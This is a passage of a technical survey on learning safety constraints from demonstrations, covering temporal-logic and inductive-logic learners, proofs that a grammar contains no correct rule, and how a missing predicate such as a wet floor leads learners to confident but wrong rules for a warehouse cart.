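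Inductive logic programming lets designers supply predicates with more meaning than a threshold. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (2023), Baert, Leroux and Simoens learned rules that use such predicates for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and for simulated traffic. Baert's later thesis, *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior* (2025), describes one round of the method. A program uses the demonstrations to infer something to forbid, then translates this into examples. It gives these to ILASP, an inductive logic programming system, along with background knowledge and a language bias. ILASP returns a general rule, which the program translates back into forbidden actions for the next round.

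The main benefit is that such rules can carry over to new places. Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, describe a traffic simulation in which the learner returned, among others, the clause

```
invalid(A) :- at(A,B,C), go(A,D), move(B,C,D,E,F), not onRoad(E,F).
```

The constraint means that an action is invalid if it moves the car to a place off the road. With coordinates alone, the learner would have had to list the off-road squares of one map, and the list would have been useless on another. The predicate onRoad makes such a list unnecessary, but it has to be supplied with the map.

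The same dependence appears when the rules need an exception. Deane and Ray put a pothole on a road, so the car had to leave the road briefly to reach its goal. Symplex handled this by learning another clause with the predicate beforePothole, which was already in its vocabulary. A person can also reject a proposed clause and direct the system towards clauses that contain a particular predicate, but that predicate must also be in the vocabulary already.

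Symplex enforces its rules through penalties and gives newer rules larger penalties, so that the new clause overrides the old one. *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Deane and Ray, 2025) also weights constraints by the order in which the system learned them. This suits social norms, which often have exceptions. It is riskier for safety constraints, because an agent may break an older rule whenever the reward is large enough. The order of learning is also a poor guide to importance, since a cart might learn to keep clear of people one week and of wet paint the next.

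None of these learners has operators for time. Inverse logic-constraint learning (ILCL) adds them. Cho, Jang and Park (2025) present it as a way to learn rules about the order of events without fixing the form of the rule in advance.

| Learner | Predicates | Connectives | Time operators | What it cannot express exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class decision trees | One feature compared with a constant | and, or | None | Limits that depend on two features together, such as v² ≤ 4d; the order of events |
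| Rule network | A weighted sum of features compared with a constant | and, or | None | Curved limits; the order of events |
| Inductive logic programming | Whatever the designers supply, such as onRoad | and, or, not | None, unless a supplied predicate refers to the past | Anything that the supplied predicates cannot define |
| ILCL | One state variable compared with a constant | and, or, not | next, eventually, always, until, release | Limits that depend on two variables together |

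An engineer could close the gap in each row by supplying another feature. For example, adding v²/d as a variable would let every learner in the table express the dry-floor limit.

### How ILCL searches for a rule

ILCL uses a temporal logic, which is a formal language for conditions over time. Its grammar, with words in place of the usual symbols, is:

```
Rule → true | false | Atom | (not Atom)
       | (Rule and Rule) | (Rule or Rule)
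       | (next Rule) | (eventually Rule) | (always Rule)
       | (Rule until Rule) | (Rule release Rule)
Atom → Var < Const | Var > Const
```

"P until Q" means that Q becomes true at some point and P holds at every step before that. "P release Q" means that Q holds up to and including the step at which P becomes true, or for the whole run if P never does. If g is the distance the cart has travelled past a gate, then (v < 1 until g > 0) requires the cart to stay below 1 m/s until it has passed the gate.

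ILCL's search follows Kim and colleagues' game. The constraint player is a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search of a kind common in symbolic regression. Its initial population includes simple rules with a single time operator. With κ state variables there are 2κ atoms whose constants are not yet set, one for each variable and direction. Applying "next", "eventually" and "always" to each gives 6κ rules, and joining each ordered pair with "until" or "release" gives 8κ² more. The total is 860 rules for ten variables and 4,004 for 22. Cho and colleagues use only the rules for a chosen subset of the variables. The program also adds random rules, made by inserting further operators into the simple ones.

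In each generation, the program fits the constants in every rule and gives the rule a score F, which is the share of the policy player's trajectories that break it. A rule that 80 of 100 trajectories break scores 0.8, as long as every demonstration satisfies it. If even one demonstration breaks the rule, F is zero, so a single recorded mistake by the expert would eliminate the true constraint.

The program then subtracts a penalty for size:

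F − ζ · F̄ · (n − 2)²

Here n is the number of operators and atoms in the rule, F̄ is the average score in the population, and ζ is a constant that the designers choose. The smallest rules, such as (always v < 4), have n = 2 and receive no penalty.

The effect of this preference depends on the vocabulary. A rule that keeps the cart within its six threshold predicates at all times needs six atoms, three "and"s, two "or"s and an "always", so n = 12 and (n − 2)² = 100. If ζ were 0.01 and the average score 0.5, the penalty would be 0.5, and a two-symbol rule that caught only 60% of the trajectories would rank above the longer rule even if the longer rule caught all of them. If r = v²/d were available as a variable, the rule (always r < 4) would have no penalty.

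The program creates the next generation of rules from the best ones by swapping parts between two rules, replacing or deleting part of one, or inserting a new operator. It also simplifies rules where it can, for example by turning "always always" into "always".

The policy player then trains an agent to earn reward under the winning rule. This is harder than with a constraint on single states, because the same place may be permitted or forbidden depending on what happened earlier. If the agent must avoid blue areas until it has reached a green one, it needs to remember whether it has reached green. ILCL converts the rule into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks this kind of history, and adds the automaton's state to what the agent observes.

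The agent learns little from a bare verdict of "violated" at the end of a run, so ILCL also measures the size of the violation. For (always v < 2), the measure, called robustness, is the smallest value of 2 − v over the run. Speeds of 1, 1.5 and 2.5 m/s give −0.5, which means the cart broke the rule by 0.5 m/s. ILCL combines the verdict and the size into one cost and spreads it evenly over the steps of the run. The agent learns to trade reward against this cost, and the weight on the cost adjusts during training.

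ILCL passes the runs that satisfy the current rule back to the genetic algorithm, which looks for a rule that these runs break but the demonstrations satisfy. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the rule whose agent acts most like the expert.

### Four tasks with known constraints

Cho and colleagues tested ILCL on four simulated tasks. In two navigation tasks, an agent moves among red, green and blue regions. In a wiping task, a roller must touch the ground only lightly until it reaches a starting point and press firmly afterwards. In the last task, a robot gripper inserts a thin peg into a shallow hole and must keep the peg touching both the hole and one of the gripper's jaws. ILCL learned from 20 demonstrations in each navigation task and 100 in each of the others.

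In the table below, a colour stands for the distance to the nearest region of that colour, and x is the roller's position relative to the starting point. "Hole" and "jaw" are the distances from the peg's edge to the hole and the jaw.

| Task | True constraint | Example of a learned rule | Runs that broke the true constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | (always red > 0.2) and (blue > 0.25 until green < 0.08) | ((always red > 0.205) and blue > 0.267) until green < 0.081 | 1.3% |
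| Navigation 2 | eventually (red < 0.06 and eventually (green < 0.05 and eventually blue < 0.04)) | ((eventually blue < 0.041) until green < 0.049) until red < 0.061 | 18.5% |
| Wiping | force < 0.05 until ((always force > 1.6) release (−0.1 < x < 0.1)) | (always force > 1.661) release (force < 0.062 until (−0.076 < x < 0.099)) | 0% |
| Peg | eventually (tilt > 34.88° and (tilt < 4.217° release jaw < 0.0053) and always hole < 0.0072) | eventually (34.68° < tilt < 39.44° and (tilt < 0.241° release jaw < 0.0055) and always hole < 0.0072) | 11.2% |

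The learned constants are mostly close to the true ones, and the rules have similar structures, but small differences in structure can matter. "P until Q" is satisfied immediately if Q is true at the start. In the first navigation task, the learned rule may therefore allow an agent that starts in the green region to enter a red one, which the true constraint forbids. In the second, an agent that starts in the red region satisfies the learned rule without ever visiting green or blue. ILCL could detect these differences only if some of its training runs started in those regions.

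The percentages in the table cover only runs that obeyed the learned rule, so they measure errors in the rule itself. An agent can also violate the true constraint by disobeying the rule ILCL learned. With both kinds of failure included, ILCL's violation rate in training on the first navigation task was as high as 32.5%, which was still 50.4% lower than that of the best of five alternatives.

Cho and colleagues then used the learned rules to train new agents in environments that were not part of ILCL's training. The navigation areas were larger, the wiping surfaces were wavy, and the holes for the peg tilted by 45° or 90°, compared with at most 10° in training. ILCL had the lowest violation rate in all four tasks. The alternatives violated the true constraint in more than 85.9% of runs, except for one that did better at wiping but often got stuck at the start.

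Even so, ILCL's agents violated the constraint in 63.3% of the transfer runs with the peg. Cho and colleagues partly blame the training method, which lets an agent trade some violations for reward. They also note that a run counts as a violation if even one time step breaks the constraint, and that the violations were small on average. The much lower 11.2% in the table supports this explanation, although it comes from one example rule and is not strictly comparable. On a real robot arm, a learned rule led to successful insertions at −25°, 60° and 90°, after four hours of further training at each angle.

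These results are good evidence that the time operators help. Three of the five alternatives learn constraints on single states and actions, so they could not represent "avoid blue until you reach green" with the features they had. ILCL also learned how to nest its operators without a template, which earlier temporal-logic learners often needed.

The results are much weaker evidence about the choice of predicates. All four true constraints are formulas in ILCL's own grammar, and every atom in them compares one supplied variable with a constant. Cho and colleagues also gave every method the features related to the true constraint. For the peg, they added its distances to the hole and to the jaw, both of which appear in the true formula. The learning problem was therefore realizable in all four tasks, and much of the vocabulary had been chosen before the search began.

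To test the vocabulary, the experimenters could either remove the distance to the hole from it or switch to a true constraint that relates two variables, such as v² ≤ 4d. ILCL would still run its fixed number of rounds and return the rule whose agent behaved most like the expert, because it has no step for reporting that the grammar contains no correct rule.

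## Proving that a grammar contains no correct rule

For some problems, an engineer or a program can prove that a grammar contains no correct rule. The proof shows that a longer search or more data will not help, and that someone has to change the vocabulary or the grammar.

In program synthesis, a specification determines which expressions are correct. *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Hu, Breck and colleagues, 2019) calls a problem unrealizable if no expression in the grammar meets the specification on every input, and realizable otherwise.

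Some problems are unrealizable with any grammar because the specification has no solution. *Program Synthesis for Non-Linear Real Arithmetic* (2026) gives an example in which no real number is a valid output for the input x = 2, and the solver cvc5 reports that the problem is unrealizable. A missing variable has the same effect. If the cart's rule has to be correct on both wet and dry floors, no grammar limited to speed and distance can produce it.

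### Why a failed search proves nothing

At any point, a search through an infinite grammar has tried only finitely many expressions, and the next one might be correct. A systematic search will eventually find a correct expression if one exists, but otherwise it may run forever. According to Hu and colleagues, ordinary synthesizers typically stop on such unrealizable problems only if the grammar contains finitely many expressions, or finitely many that behave differently.

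The cart's threshold grammar is of the latter kind. It has infinitely many rules, but its predicates only test whether a speed or distance equals one of the 11 constants, lies between two neighbouring ones, or is above 10. That makes 22 cases for each variable and 22 × 22 = 484 groups of states. Each rule permits some groups and forbids the rest, so there are 2⁴⁸⁴ rules with different effects, a number with 146 digits. A search that tried each one once would be finite but would take too long to complete in practice.

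*Accelerating Protocol Synthesis and Detecting Unrealizability with Interpretation Reduction* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2025) reduces the number of candidates by grouping expressions that give the same values on the counterexamples found so far. For example, x and x + x are in the same group as long as x has been 0 in every counterexample. After four counterexamples, the cart's threshold rules fall into at most 2⁴ = 16 groups, because each rule either permits or forbids each of the four states. If every group gets at least one state wrong, the problem is unrealizable. On communication protocols, their program recognised five times as many unrealizable problems as the best earlier tool. The program is guaranteed to stop only if the number of groups is finite. It may not be finite for the product vocabulary, because v, v × v, v × v × v and so on can all have different values.

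### Two states that every rule treats alike

The simplest proof that a grammar contains no correct rule uses two states. When a rule combines predicates with "and", "or" and "not", whether it permits a state depends only on which of those predicates are true in that state. If every predicate in the vocabulary has the same truth value in two states, each rule either permits both or forbids both. So if one state is safe and the other is unsafe, no rule is correct.

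The cart is moving at v = 2 with a person at d = 1.5. On a dry floor it needs 2²/4 = 1 m to stop, so the state is safe. On a wet floor it needs 2²/2 = 2 m and hits the person. The two states agree on every predicate in the threshold and product vocabularies, because those predicates use only speed and distance. So no rule in either vocabulary can be correct on both floors. Adding the predicate "wet" separates the two states.

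The same test can detect constants that are too far apart. On a dry floor with a person 0.5 m away, the cart can stop in time from 1.2 m/s, which takes 0.36 m, but not from 1.8 m/s, which takes 0.81 m. Both speeds lie between the constants 1 and 2, so all 44 threshold predicates have the same values in both states. The product vocabulary can separate the states with (v × v) ≤ (4 × d).

The converse also holds if the vocabulary has finitely many predicates. When no safe state agrees with an unsafe one on every predicate, some combination of the predicates is a correct rule. We can describe each pattern of truth values that occurs among the safe states by joining its true predicates and the negations of its false ones with "and". Joining these descriptions with "or" gives the rule. Every safe state satisfies the description of its own pattern, and no unsafe state satisfies any of them, since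 no unsafe state shares a pattern with a safe one. With n predicates there are at most 2ⁿ patterns, so the rule is finite, though it may be very long.

With infinitely many predicates, a grammar can lack a correct rule even if its predicates distinguish every pair of states. For example, if the threshold vocabulary had a constant for every fraction, any two different combinations of speed and distance would differ on some predicate, but no finite rule would match the curve v² = 4d exactly.

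A large vocabulary also makes conflicts harder to find in recorded data. Suppose the cart crashes on a wet floor at v = 2 and d = 1.5, and stops safely on a dry floor at v = 2 and d = 1.49. The threshold predicates cannot separate these runs, so the test finds a conflict. The product vocabulary can separate them with (75 × d) ≤ 112, if 75 and 112 are written as products of smaller constants. A rule using this predicate would permit 2 m/s with a person 1.49 m away and forbid it with the person 1 cm further away. An engineer could exclude such rules by requiring that any speed permitted at one distance is also permitted at every greater distance, and then no rule would fit both runs.

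### Grammars that limit the combinations

If the grammar restricts how predicates may combine, a conflicting pair still proves that a problem is unrealizable, but the absence of such a pair no longer proves that a correct rule exists.

For example, suppose the threshold grammar allows "and" but not "or" or "not". On a dry floor, the cart can stop in time when v = 1 and d = 1, or when v = 4 and d = 4, but not when v = 4 and d = 1. The threshold v ≤ 2 separates the unsafe state from the first safe state, and 2 ≤ d separates it from the second, so there is no conflicting pair. Yet the unsafe state has the speed of one safe state and the distance of the other. It therefore satisfies every threshold that both safe states satisfy, so any rule that permits both of them also permits the unsafe state.

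*Constraint Acquisition* (Bessière, Koriche and colleagues, 2017) gives an exact test for whether any rule that uses only "and" fits the data. The test discards every predicate that some safe example violates, since a correct rule cannot contain it, and joins the rest with "and". The result is the strictest rule that permits all the safe examples. If it also permits an unsafe example, no rule of this kind fits the data. The running time grows in proportion to the number of examples times the number of predicates.

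### Turning a grammar into a program

Grammars for arithmetic expressions need other methods. One of Hu and colleagues' examples asks for the larger of two whole numbers x and y, using the grammar

```
Start → Start + Start | x | y | 0 | 1
```

Every expression in this grammar has the form ax + by + c, where a, b and c are whole numbers. Four inputs are enough to show that no such expression always gives the larger of x and y. The input (0, 0) should give 0, so c = 0. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) should both give 1, so a = 1 and b = 1. But then (1, 1) gives 2 instead of 1.

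Hu and colleagues' tool, NOPE, automates such proofs by turning the grammar into a program. The program builds an expression by choosing productions arbitrarily, and calculates the expression's value on each example input as it goes. Each possible run therefore corresponds to one expression. The same choices must apply to every input, or the program could use x for one input and y for another. At the end, the program checks whether every value is correct. SeaHorn, a standard program-analysis tool, tries to prove that no run can pass this check. If it succeeds, the problem is unrealizable.

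NOPE adds inputs as needed. With (0, 1) as the only input, x + 1 passes the check. A solver finds that x + 1 fails on (0, 0), so NOPE adds that input and tries again. Once NOPE has all four inputs, SeaHorn proves in half a second that no expression passes.

Hu and colleagues tested NOPE on 132 problems, which they made by restricting the grammars of 60 problems from a synthesis competition. NOPE proved 59 of the 132 unrealizable, taking about 16 seconds on average. The existing synthesizers could not prove any of them unrealizable.

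| Restriction on the grammar | Problems | Proved by NOPE |
|---|---|---|
| One if-then-else fewer than the solution needs | 57 | 13 |
| One addition fewer than the solution needs | 30 | 1 |
| Unsuitable constants, such as only 2 when the solution needs odd numbers | 45 | 45 |

The results depend heavily on the size of the grammar. NOPE solved every problem that had at most 15 productions and needed at most nine inputs. All but one of the problems with restricted addition had grammars with at least 130 productions, and NOPE solved none of these. So if NOPE fails to prove a grammar inadequate, that is not evidence that the grammar is adequate.

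### Calculating every possible output

In *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems*, Hu, D'Antoni and colleagues (2020) describe NAY, which calculates the set of outputs that a grammar can produce on the examples. Suppose the target is 2x + 2 and the grammar is

```
Start → x + x + x + Start | 0
```

For x = 1, the grammar can produce only 0, 3, 6 and so on, but the correct output is 4. This one input is therefore enough to prove the problem unrealizable, even though the grammar generates infinitely many expressions.

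NAY tracks the outputs for several inputs together. For x = 1 and x = 2, this grammar produces the pairs (0, 0), (3, 6), (6, 12) and so on, all multiples of (3, 6). The exact method describes all possible outputs as a finite collection of such patterns, each with a starting point and steps that can repeat any number of times. It always gives an answer for linear integer arithmetic, with or without if-then-else, when there are finitely many examples. This guarantee does not cover the cart's product vocabulary, which multiplies variables together.

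The approximate method calculates a larger set that is easier to describe and contains every output the grammar can produce. If this set contains no correct output, the problem is unrealizable. If it contains one, the result is inconclusive, because the grammar may not be able to produce that output. NAY proved 70 of the 132 problems unrealizable, including 11 that NOPE could not solve.

### Proofs about infinitely many inputs

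NOPE and NAY both search for a finite set of inputs that no expression in the grammar handles correctly in full. Some unrealizable problems have no such set. For example, if the cart's threshold vocabulary had a constant for every fraction, a rule with enough steps could fit any finite list of dry-floor tests, but no rule would be correct for all speeds and distances.

*Unrealizability Logic* (Kim, D'Antoni and Reps, 2023) presents a proof system that can handle such cases. The system extends a standard method for proving facts about one program to all the programs that a grammar can produce. The main step is to find a property of each placeholder and check that every production preserves it. In one of the paper's examples, a program must set x equal to y, but the grammar only allows it to compare y with constants and set x to constants. For any finite list of values of y, some program gets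 them all right by handling each value separately. But every program contains only finitely many constants, so it can be right for only finitely many values of y.

A person has to write these proofs by hand or use a program that can. In *Automating Unrealizability Logic*, Nagy, Kim and colleagues (2024) presented the first such program, Wuldo. It can prove facts about infinitely many inputs if a person supplies the properties of the placeholders, and it sometimes finds those properties itself. They also corrected an error in the 2023 paper, which had overstated what its proof system could prove about programs with loops. The cart's rules have no loops, so the error does not affect them.

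The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every grammar whether it contains a solution. Kim, D'Antoni and Reps prove this even for grammars without loops. They translate each instruction of a simple kind of computer program into a production, and define the task as setting a certain variable to 1, which only the "halt" instruction does. The grammar then contains a solution exactly when the original program halts, which no algorithm can determine in every case.

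However, the problem is decidable even with loops if the variables can take only finitely many values. There are then only finitely many ways to match inputs with outputs, so a program can work out which ones the grammar produces. A controller that stores speed and distance in a fixed number of bits meets this condition, though the calculation may be far too large to carry out.

### When a learner chooses the questions

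Constraint acquisition methods learn constraint networks, sets of constraints that must all hold at once, as in a timetable. The learner starts with a set of candidate constraints built from a fixed list of relations, such as ≤ and ≠. An interactive learner shows a user some values for the variables and asks whether they are acceptable. If the user says yes, the learner removes every candidate that those values violate. If the user says no, it asks about smaller parts of the example to find a constraint that the example violates.

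Learning has "collapsed" when no network of candidates fits all the answers. If the answers are correct, a collapse proves that the target is outside the candidate set. But a target outside the set does not always cause a collapse, because the learner may never ask the question that would reveal the problem. Tsouros and Stergiou (2021), in *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition*, explain that the learner QuAcq asks only about examples that at least one remaining candidate rejects. It assumes that all other examples are acceptable.

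Suppose QuAcq has to learn the cart's dry-floor limit from the candidates v ≤ d, v ≠ d and v ≥ d, which compare speed and distance as plain numbers. It might begin with these questions:

| Speed v | Distance d | Answer | Candidate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | safe | v ≤ d |
| 1 | 1 | safe | v ≠ d |
| 1 | 2 | safe | v ≥ d |

No candidates remain, so QuAcq stops and returns an empty network, which permits every state. It never queries v = 4 and d = 3, where the cart would hit the person. If it had started with that query, it would have learned v ≤ d. That rule forbids the first safe state in the table and permits v = 5 with d = 5, although the cart needs 6.25 m to stop.

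Bessière and colleagues' test for "and" rules would have found the problem if it had received both a safe example (v = 2, d = 1) and an unsafe one (v = 4, d = 3). The safe example rules out v ≤ d, and the unsafe one satisfies both other candidates.

In *Learning constraints through partial queries* (2023), Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues acknowledge that the original QuAcq can collapse or settle on a wrong network when the target is outside the candidate set. Their newer version, QuAcq2, assumes that the target is in the set. It never collapses, and it returns the last network that fits the answers even if that assumption is false. *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023) makes the same assumption, "like other works". Designers can try to make this assumption true by adding constraints by hand, as *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive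 Refinement* (2025) does with a constraint on exam days for a university timetable.

### Specifications and labels

All these proofs require either a specification or trusted labels for both safe and unsafe examples. With a specification, a solver can search directly for a conflicting pair of states with exactly the same speed and distance. It will find the pair at v = 2 and d = 1.5 only if the specification includes the longer stopping distance on wet floors.

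Labelled examples can reveal a conflict even if nobody knows about the effect of water in advance, but someone has to record both outcomes. A crash on a wet floor and a safe stop on a dry one will reveal it even if the records do not include the floor's condition. Demonstrations of safe driving alone cannot reveal the conflict because they include no crashes.

The labels also have to be correct. Tsouros and Stergiou assume that users answer every question correctly, as is usual in the field. If someone records a safe stop as a crash, the mistake can look like a missing predicate. Engineers should therefore repeat both runs before they change the vocabulary. If the conflict persists, the vocabulary is missing a predicate. The conflict doesn't identify which one, but a learner can use the two states to look for a new predicate that separates them.

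## How a missing predicate goes unnoticed

To prove that a vocabulary is inadequate, an engineer needs a specification or trusted labels for both safe and unsafe states. Without them, a learner can lack a predicate and still finish normally. The argument that it will then return a wrong rule with confidence has four premises:

1. No rule in the hypothesis space is correct.
2. The learner always returns a rule from that space.
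3. The data do not contradict the returned rule by more than the noise the learner tolerates.
4. The learner's uncertainty is only about which rule in the space is correct.

If all four are true, every rule the learner can choose is wrong. The data don't show the error, and neither does the learner's confidence, which is calculated on the assumption that one of those rules is right.

A hypothesis space without a correct rule can still be harmless. If the cart never leaves dry floors, it doesn't need the predicate wet. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formalizes a similar idea for rewards. A learner with a wrong model of how its data arise is robust to the mistake if it always ends up with a reward equivalent to the true one. However, even research on imperfect hypothesis spaces may assume that the most important space is complete. *Efficient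 Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) allows for experts whose behaviour the learner cannot copy exactly, but assumes the true reward is among the learner's candidates.

The premise that the learner always returns a rule is true of ILCL, the temporal-logic learner by Cho and colleagues, but not of programs that can report failure, such as a constraint learner that stops when no candidate fits the answers.

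### Safe drives on wet and dry floors

Suppose a driver steers the warehouse cart on both floors and always stops in time, though often only just. The learner has no predicate for wet floors and chooses among the eight rules (v × v) ≤ (k × d), with k from 1 to 8. Like the constraint player in Kim and colleagues' game, it picks the strictest rule that the driver never broke.

On dry floors the driver reaches v² = 4d, which rules out k = 1, 2 and 3. On wet floors the driver keeps to v² ≤ 2d, so those states also satisfy v² ≤ 4d. The learner therefore returns k = 4, the dry-floor limit. More safe drives would not change the result, because every safe drive on either floor satisfies the dry-floor limit.

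On a wet floor this rule permits collisions. At the rule's limit, the cart is v²/4 metres from the person when it starts to brake. Braking at 1 m/s² over d metres lowers the square of its speed by 2d, which here is v²/2. The cart therefore hits the person at √(v²/2), or about 71% of its original speed. The wet floor has the same effect as weaker brakes, but the records do not include whether the floor was wet.

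The recordings do contain a clue, because the driver loses time by approaching people more slowly on wet floors. Chou and colleagues' method treats a driver's choice not to take a faster trajectory as evidence that some state on it is forbidden. If the dry-floor recordings show that every state on the faster approach is safe, no set of forbidden states can explain both the wet-floor and dry-floor drives, and a learner that assumed a perfect driver would reach a contradiction.

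Real drivers sometimes waste time for no reason, so practical learners, such as the one Chou and colleagues used in the driving simulator, allow for some inefficiency. The more inefficiency a learner allows for, the more easily it can classify slow driving on wet floors as inefficient.

### Twenty misses in a thousand

Noise can hide the missing predicate in labelled data too. Suppose that someone has labelled 1,000 states as safe or unsafe, 950 of them on dry floors and 50 on wet ones. In 400 of these states, v² lies between 2d and 4d. Of these, 380 are on dry floors and are safe, while 20 are on wet floors and are unsafe. If both groups are spread evenly between the two limits, three of the learner's rules perform as follows:

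| Rule | Safe states forbidden | Unsafe states permitted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (v × v) ≤ (2 × d) | 380 | 0 | 62% |
| (v × v) ≤ (3 × d) | 190 | 10 | 80% |
| (v × v) ≤ (4 × d) | 0 | 20 | 98% |

A learner that expects about 2% of labels to be wrong will accept the dry-floor rule and attribute its 20 misses to bad labels, even though the cart would hit somebody in all 20 states.

The table also contains a rule, v² ≤ 2d, that permits no unsafe state. The learner rejects it because it forbids 380 safe states, but a learner that weighted permitting an unsafe state as more than 19 times as bad as forbidding a safe one would choose it. So a vocabulary that contains no correct rule may still contain a safe one. Changing the weights does not help a learner whose rule must permit every demonstration, because the driver's fastest approaches on dry floors break v² ≤ 2d.

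The 20 misses also all fall among the 400 states between the two limits. If 20 labelling errors were scattered at random over the 1,000 states, the chance of this would be about 0.4²⁰, or one in 90 million. The 98% accuracy figure doesn't show where or when the misses occurred, but an engineer who plotted them would find them all on the permitted side of the boundary. Their dates might help as well, since floors tend to be wet on rainy days or after cleaning.

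A learner that tolerated no noise would detect that none of its rules fits these labels, but a single wrong label could also prevent it from finding a rule that fits.

### Why more data can raise confidence in a wrong rule

A Bayesian learner gives each rule a probability and updates it with every observation. Suppose it assumes that each label has a 2% chance of being wrong. Whenever one rule matches a label and another does not, the learner multiplies the odds of the first against the second by 0.98/0.02 = 49.

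In the cart's data, the dry-floor rule is right 980 times and the rule with k = 3 is right 800 times. A learner that starts with equal odds finishes with odds of 49¹⁸⁰ to one in favour of the dry-floor rule, a number with 305 digits. On average, each new state doubles the odds. After 20 states, the odds are typically about a million to one, although both rules are wrong.

This is an instance of a general result about Bayesian learning when the truth lies outside the hypothesis space. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that beliefs concentrate near the available model that is closest to the truth. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

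E[log(p₀(x) / p(x))],

where p₀(x) is the true probability of an observation x, p(x) is its probability according to the model, and E is the average over observations drawn from the true distribution. The divergence is zero if the model is exactly right and grows as the model gives less probability to what really happens. In the cart example, the dry-floor rule is the closest because wet floors are rare in the data. More data from the same warehouse would only concentrate the learner's beliefs further on that rule.

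The theorem requires that the observations be independent draws from one distribution, that the smallest divergence be finite, that the prior give enough probability to models near the closest one, and that the set of models not be too complex. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses examples to show that the usual condition on the prior is not enough by itself. Successive states in one drive are not independent, so the theorem does not apply directly to recorded trajectories.

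Beliefs may also fail to settle. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions they become confined to a set of models, but the set can contain more than one model and beliefs need not converge within it. Suppose the cart's learner considers only the limits v² ≤ 2d and v² ≤ 4d, and that half of the states between these limits are on wet floors. Each wet state then multiplies the odds in favour of the wet-floor limit by 49, and each dry state divides them by 49. After 100 of these states, one kind will typically outnumber the other by about 10, which gives odds of 49¹⁰, or 8 × 10¹⁶ to one. The learner will be almost certain of one rule and may later become almost certain of the other. An engineer who looked only at the final answer would miss these swings, which a record of the odds would show.

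Error bars have the same weakness. Suppose a learner assumes that the cart always takes the same distance to stop from 4 m/s, and that each test measures this distance with a normally distributed error of about 1 m. But 95% of the tests are on dry floors, where the cart stops in 4 m, and 5% are on wet floors, where it needs 8 m. The average is 4.2 m. If the learner starts with no preference among distances, its 95% interval is about 4.2 ± 0.2 m after 100 tests and 4.2 ± 0.02 m after 10,000. The interval shrinks around a distance at which the cart never stops. With a person 5 m ahead, the learner would be confident that the cart can stop in time, but on a wet floor the cart would hit the person at about 2.4 m/s.

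The width of the interval can also be wrong. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) gives a simple example in which the learner assumes the wrong spread for its measurements. If the true standard deviation is three times the assumed one, a 95% interval contains the true average only about 49% of the time, and collecting more data does not fix this.

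Kleijn and van der Vaart also show that a learner can recover the correct curve from noisy data even if it wrongly assumes that the errors are normally distributed. For the cart, a mistake about the distribution of the measurement noise may therefore be harmless, but a missing variable that moves the boundary between safe and unsafe states is much more serious.

Several methods for learning constraints report uncertainty, but only about rules or regions they can already describe. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method that attaches a confidence level to the constraint it learns. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a program that requests demonstrations from new start and goal states, chosen to reduce its uncertainty about the constraint. If such a program could represent only speed and distance,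 it could request demonstrations of approaches at untested speeds and distances but not on a wet floor.

### Measuring whether any hypothesis fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that even methods that track uncertainty assume that one of their hypotheses is correct. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but it detects that the push changed its distance from the table, so it wrongly learns to move closer to the table.

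Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extend this work to full demonstrations. Their robot learns preferences about how to carry out a task, which it represents as costs, but the approach bears on constraints too. It uses a common model of human behaviour, in which people usually choose low-cost trajectories but make mistakes:

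P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / ∫ exp(−β θ·Φ(x′)) dx′

Here x is the demonstrated trajectory, and the integral runs over every trajectory x′ the person could have chosen. Φ(x) lists the totals of the known features, such as distance from the table, and θ gives each feature a weight, so θ·Φ(x) is the total cost. β describes how consistently the person keeps costs low. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the lowest-cost trajectory.

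Designers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues let the robot infer it together with θ. If some set of weights makes the demonstration nearly optimal, the robot assigns a high β to those weights. If the demonstration looks far from optimal under every set of weights, only low values of β make it at all probable. The robot can flag a problem when the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every θ. This makes the fourth premise of the argument false, because the robot's uncertainty now includes the possibility that no hypothesis explains the person well.

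Doubling θ and halving β gives the same probabilities, so Bobu and colleagues fix the length of θ to make values of β comparable. In the demonstration experiments, the robot considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. It approximated the integral with 1,500 sampled trajectories.

### What the robot noticed and what it missed

Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

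When participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β, and the robot clearly identified the laptop from most of those 10. The other two passed too close to it. With all 12 combined, the robot still identified the laptop, but the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for one of the best single demonstrations.

Participants then tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for that distance. No set of weights explained their actions well, so the robot assigned a low β to every set, as Bobu and colleagues had hoped.

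The same instruction had a different result when the participants started from a different position. Some participants' paths now also stayed away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence from such a path that the person wanted to avoid it. Other participants ignored the laptop and took a short path, and their demonstrations gave a low β. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence, but it still leaned towards inferring that people wanted to avoid the laptop. So a missing feature can go unnoticed if a known feature happens to vary with it, and more varied demonstrations can help to separate the two.

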